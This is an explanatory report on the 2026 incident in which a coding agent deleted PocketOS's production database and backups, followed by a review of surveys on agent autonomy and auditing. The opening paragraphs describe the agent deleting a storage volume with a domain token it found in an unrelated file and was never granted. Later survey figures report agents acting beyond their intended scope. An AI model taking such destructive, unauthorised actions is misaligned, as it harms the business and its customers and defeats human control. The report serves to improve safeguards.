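In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. According to the founder, Jer Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it came across a credential that didn't match, and it tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. Crane says in a press report in the AI Incident Database that a single request deleted the database and the backups on the same volume in nine seconds.

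Nobody had given the agent a credential for that deletion. In an unrelated file, it found a token that PocketOS had created to manage web domains. Crane says the token had "blanket authority" over Railway's programming interface and that Railway gave no warning of this. Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reproduces the command, an ordinary deletion request with the token attached.

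At least three controls were missing. A token for domains should not have been able to delete data, deleting live data should have required confirmation, and the backups should have been stored elsewhere. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor, reports a 30-hour outage. Early reports described the data as lost, but Railway later restored it and applied its 48-hour delay on deletions more widely, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

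Nobody can react in nine seconds, so an emergency procedure would not have helped. A delay before permanent deletion gives people time to intervene. The incident also shows that an agent's real permissions include those of every credential it can find. The retailer should look for forgotten keys in the files its agent can read, and repeat the search at each review.

### What surveys report about company practice

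In October 2026, trade publications reported that 70% of organisations let AI agents act without human sign-off, while only 49% could audit every action. The figures come from a survey published by Illumio of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets.

Zorz reports that 70% now allow AI decisions and actions "that would have required human approval a year ago", which is a narrower claim than the headline. A company that now lets an agent reset passwords would count, even if people still approved everything else. The 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes, while 84% said yes to the less demanding question of whether they had visibility into how AI systems access data and systems.

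The two groups must overlap. If the same people answered both questions, 51% did not claim a full audit, and the smallest possible overlap with the 70% is:

70% + 51% − 100% = 21%

So at least a fifth of the organisations, and possibly as many as 51%, had removed an approval in the past year without being able to audit everything their agents did.

Only a quarter of respondents named an explicit definition of permitted actions as one of their two main controls, making it the least chosen option. Yet 69% agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than trying to predict every threat, according to Lagonsin (2026), in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*. Another finding was that 26% were comfortable letting AI grant or withdraw access permissions without supervision, which would let an agent cause the growth in permissions that reviews are meant to catch. Illumio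 sells software that restricts access inside networks, so the emphasis on access suits its business.

Other surveys point in the same direction, though their questions differ:

- Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports that over half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own.
- In a survey of 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence, which sells protection for agents, 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% had done the work to ensure it, according to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026).
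- In the same survey, 65% had seen agents act beyond their intended scope, as Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reports.
- Gravitee surveyed 919 executives and practitioners. Of the executives, 82% said their policies protected them from unauthorised agent actions, but only 21% had a live view of what their agents were doing, according to OODA Loop's *Most enterprises can't stop stage-three AI agent threats, VentureBeat survey finds*.

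These survey results are people's opinions of their own companies, and most of the sponsors sell products or services meant to fix the problems reported. Small changes in wording also matter a great deal. In Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), a survey of 1,253 people, 91% learned what an agent had done only after it had acted. This figure is not necessarily alarming, because the same description fits the retailer's $40 refunds, which the agent pays on its own and staff check the next day.

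The surveys can't show whether practice is getting better or worse, because they cover different capabilities and different respondents. Help Net Security's *AI agents have access to key data across the enterprise* reports a 2025 survey in which 52% of companies said they could track and audit all the data that agents used or shared. The 49% in Illumio's survey concerns actions rather than data.
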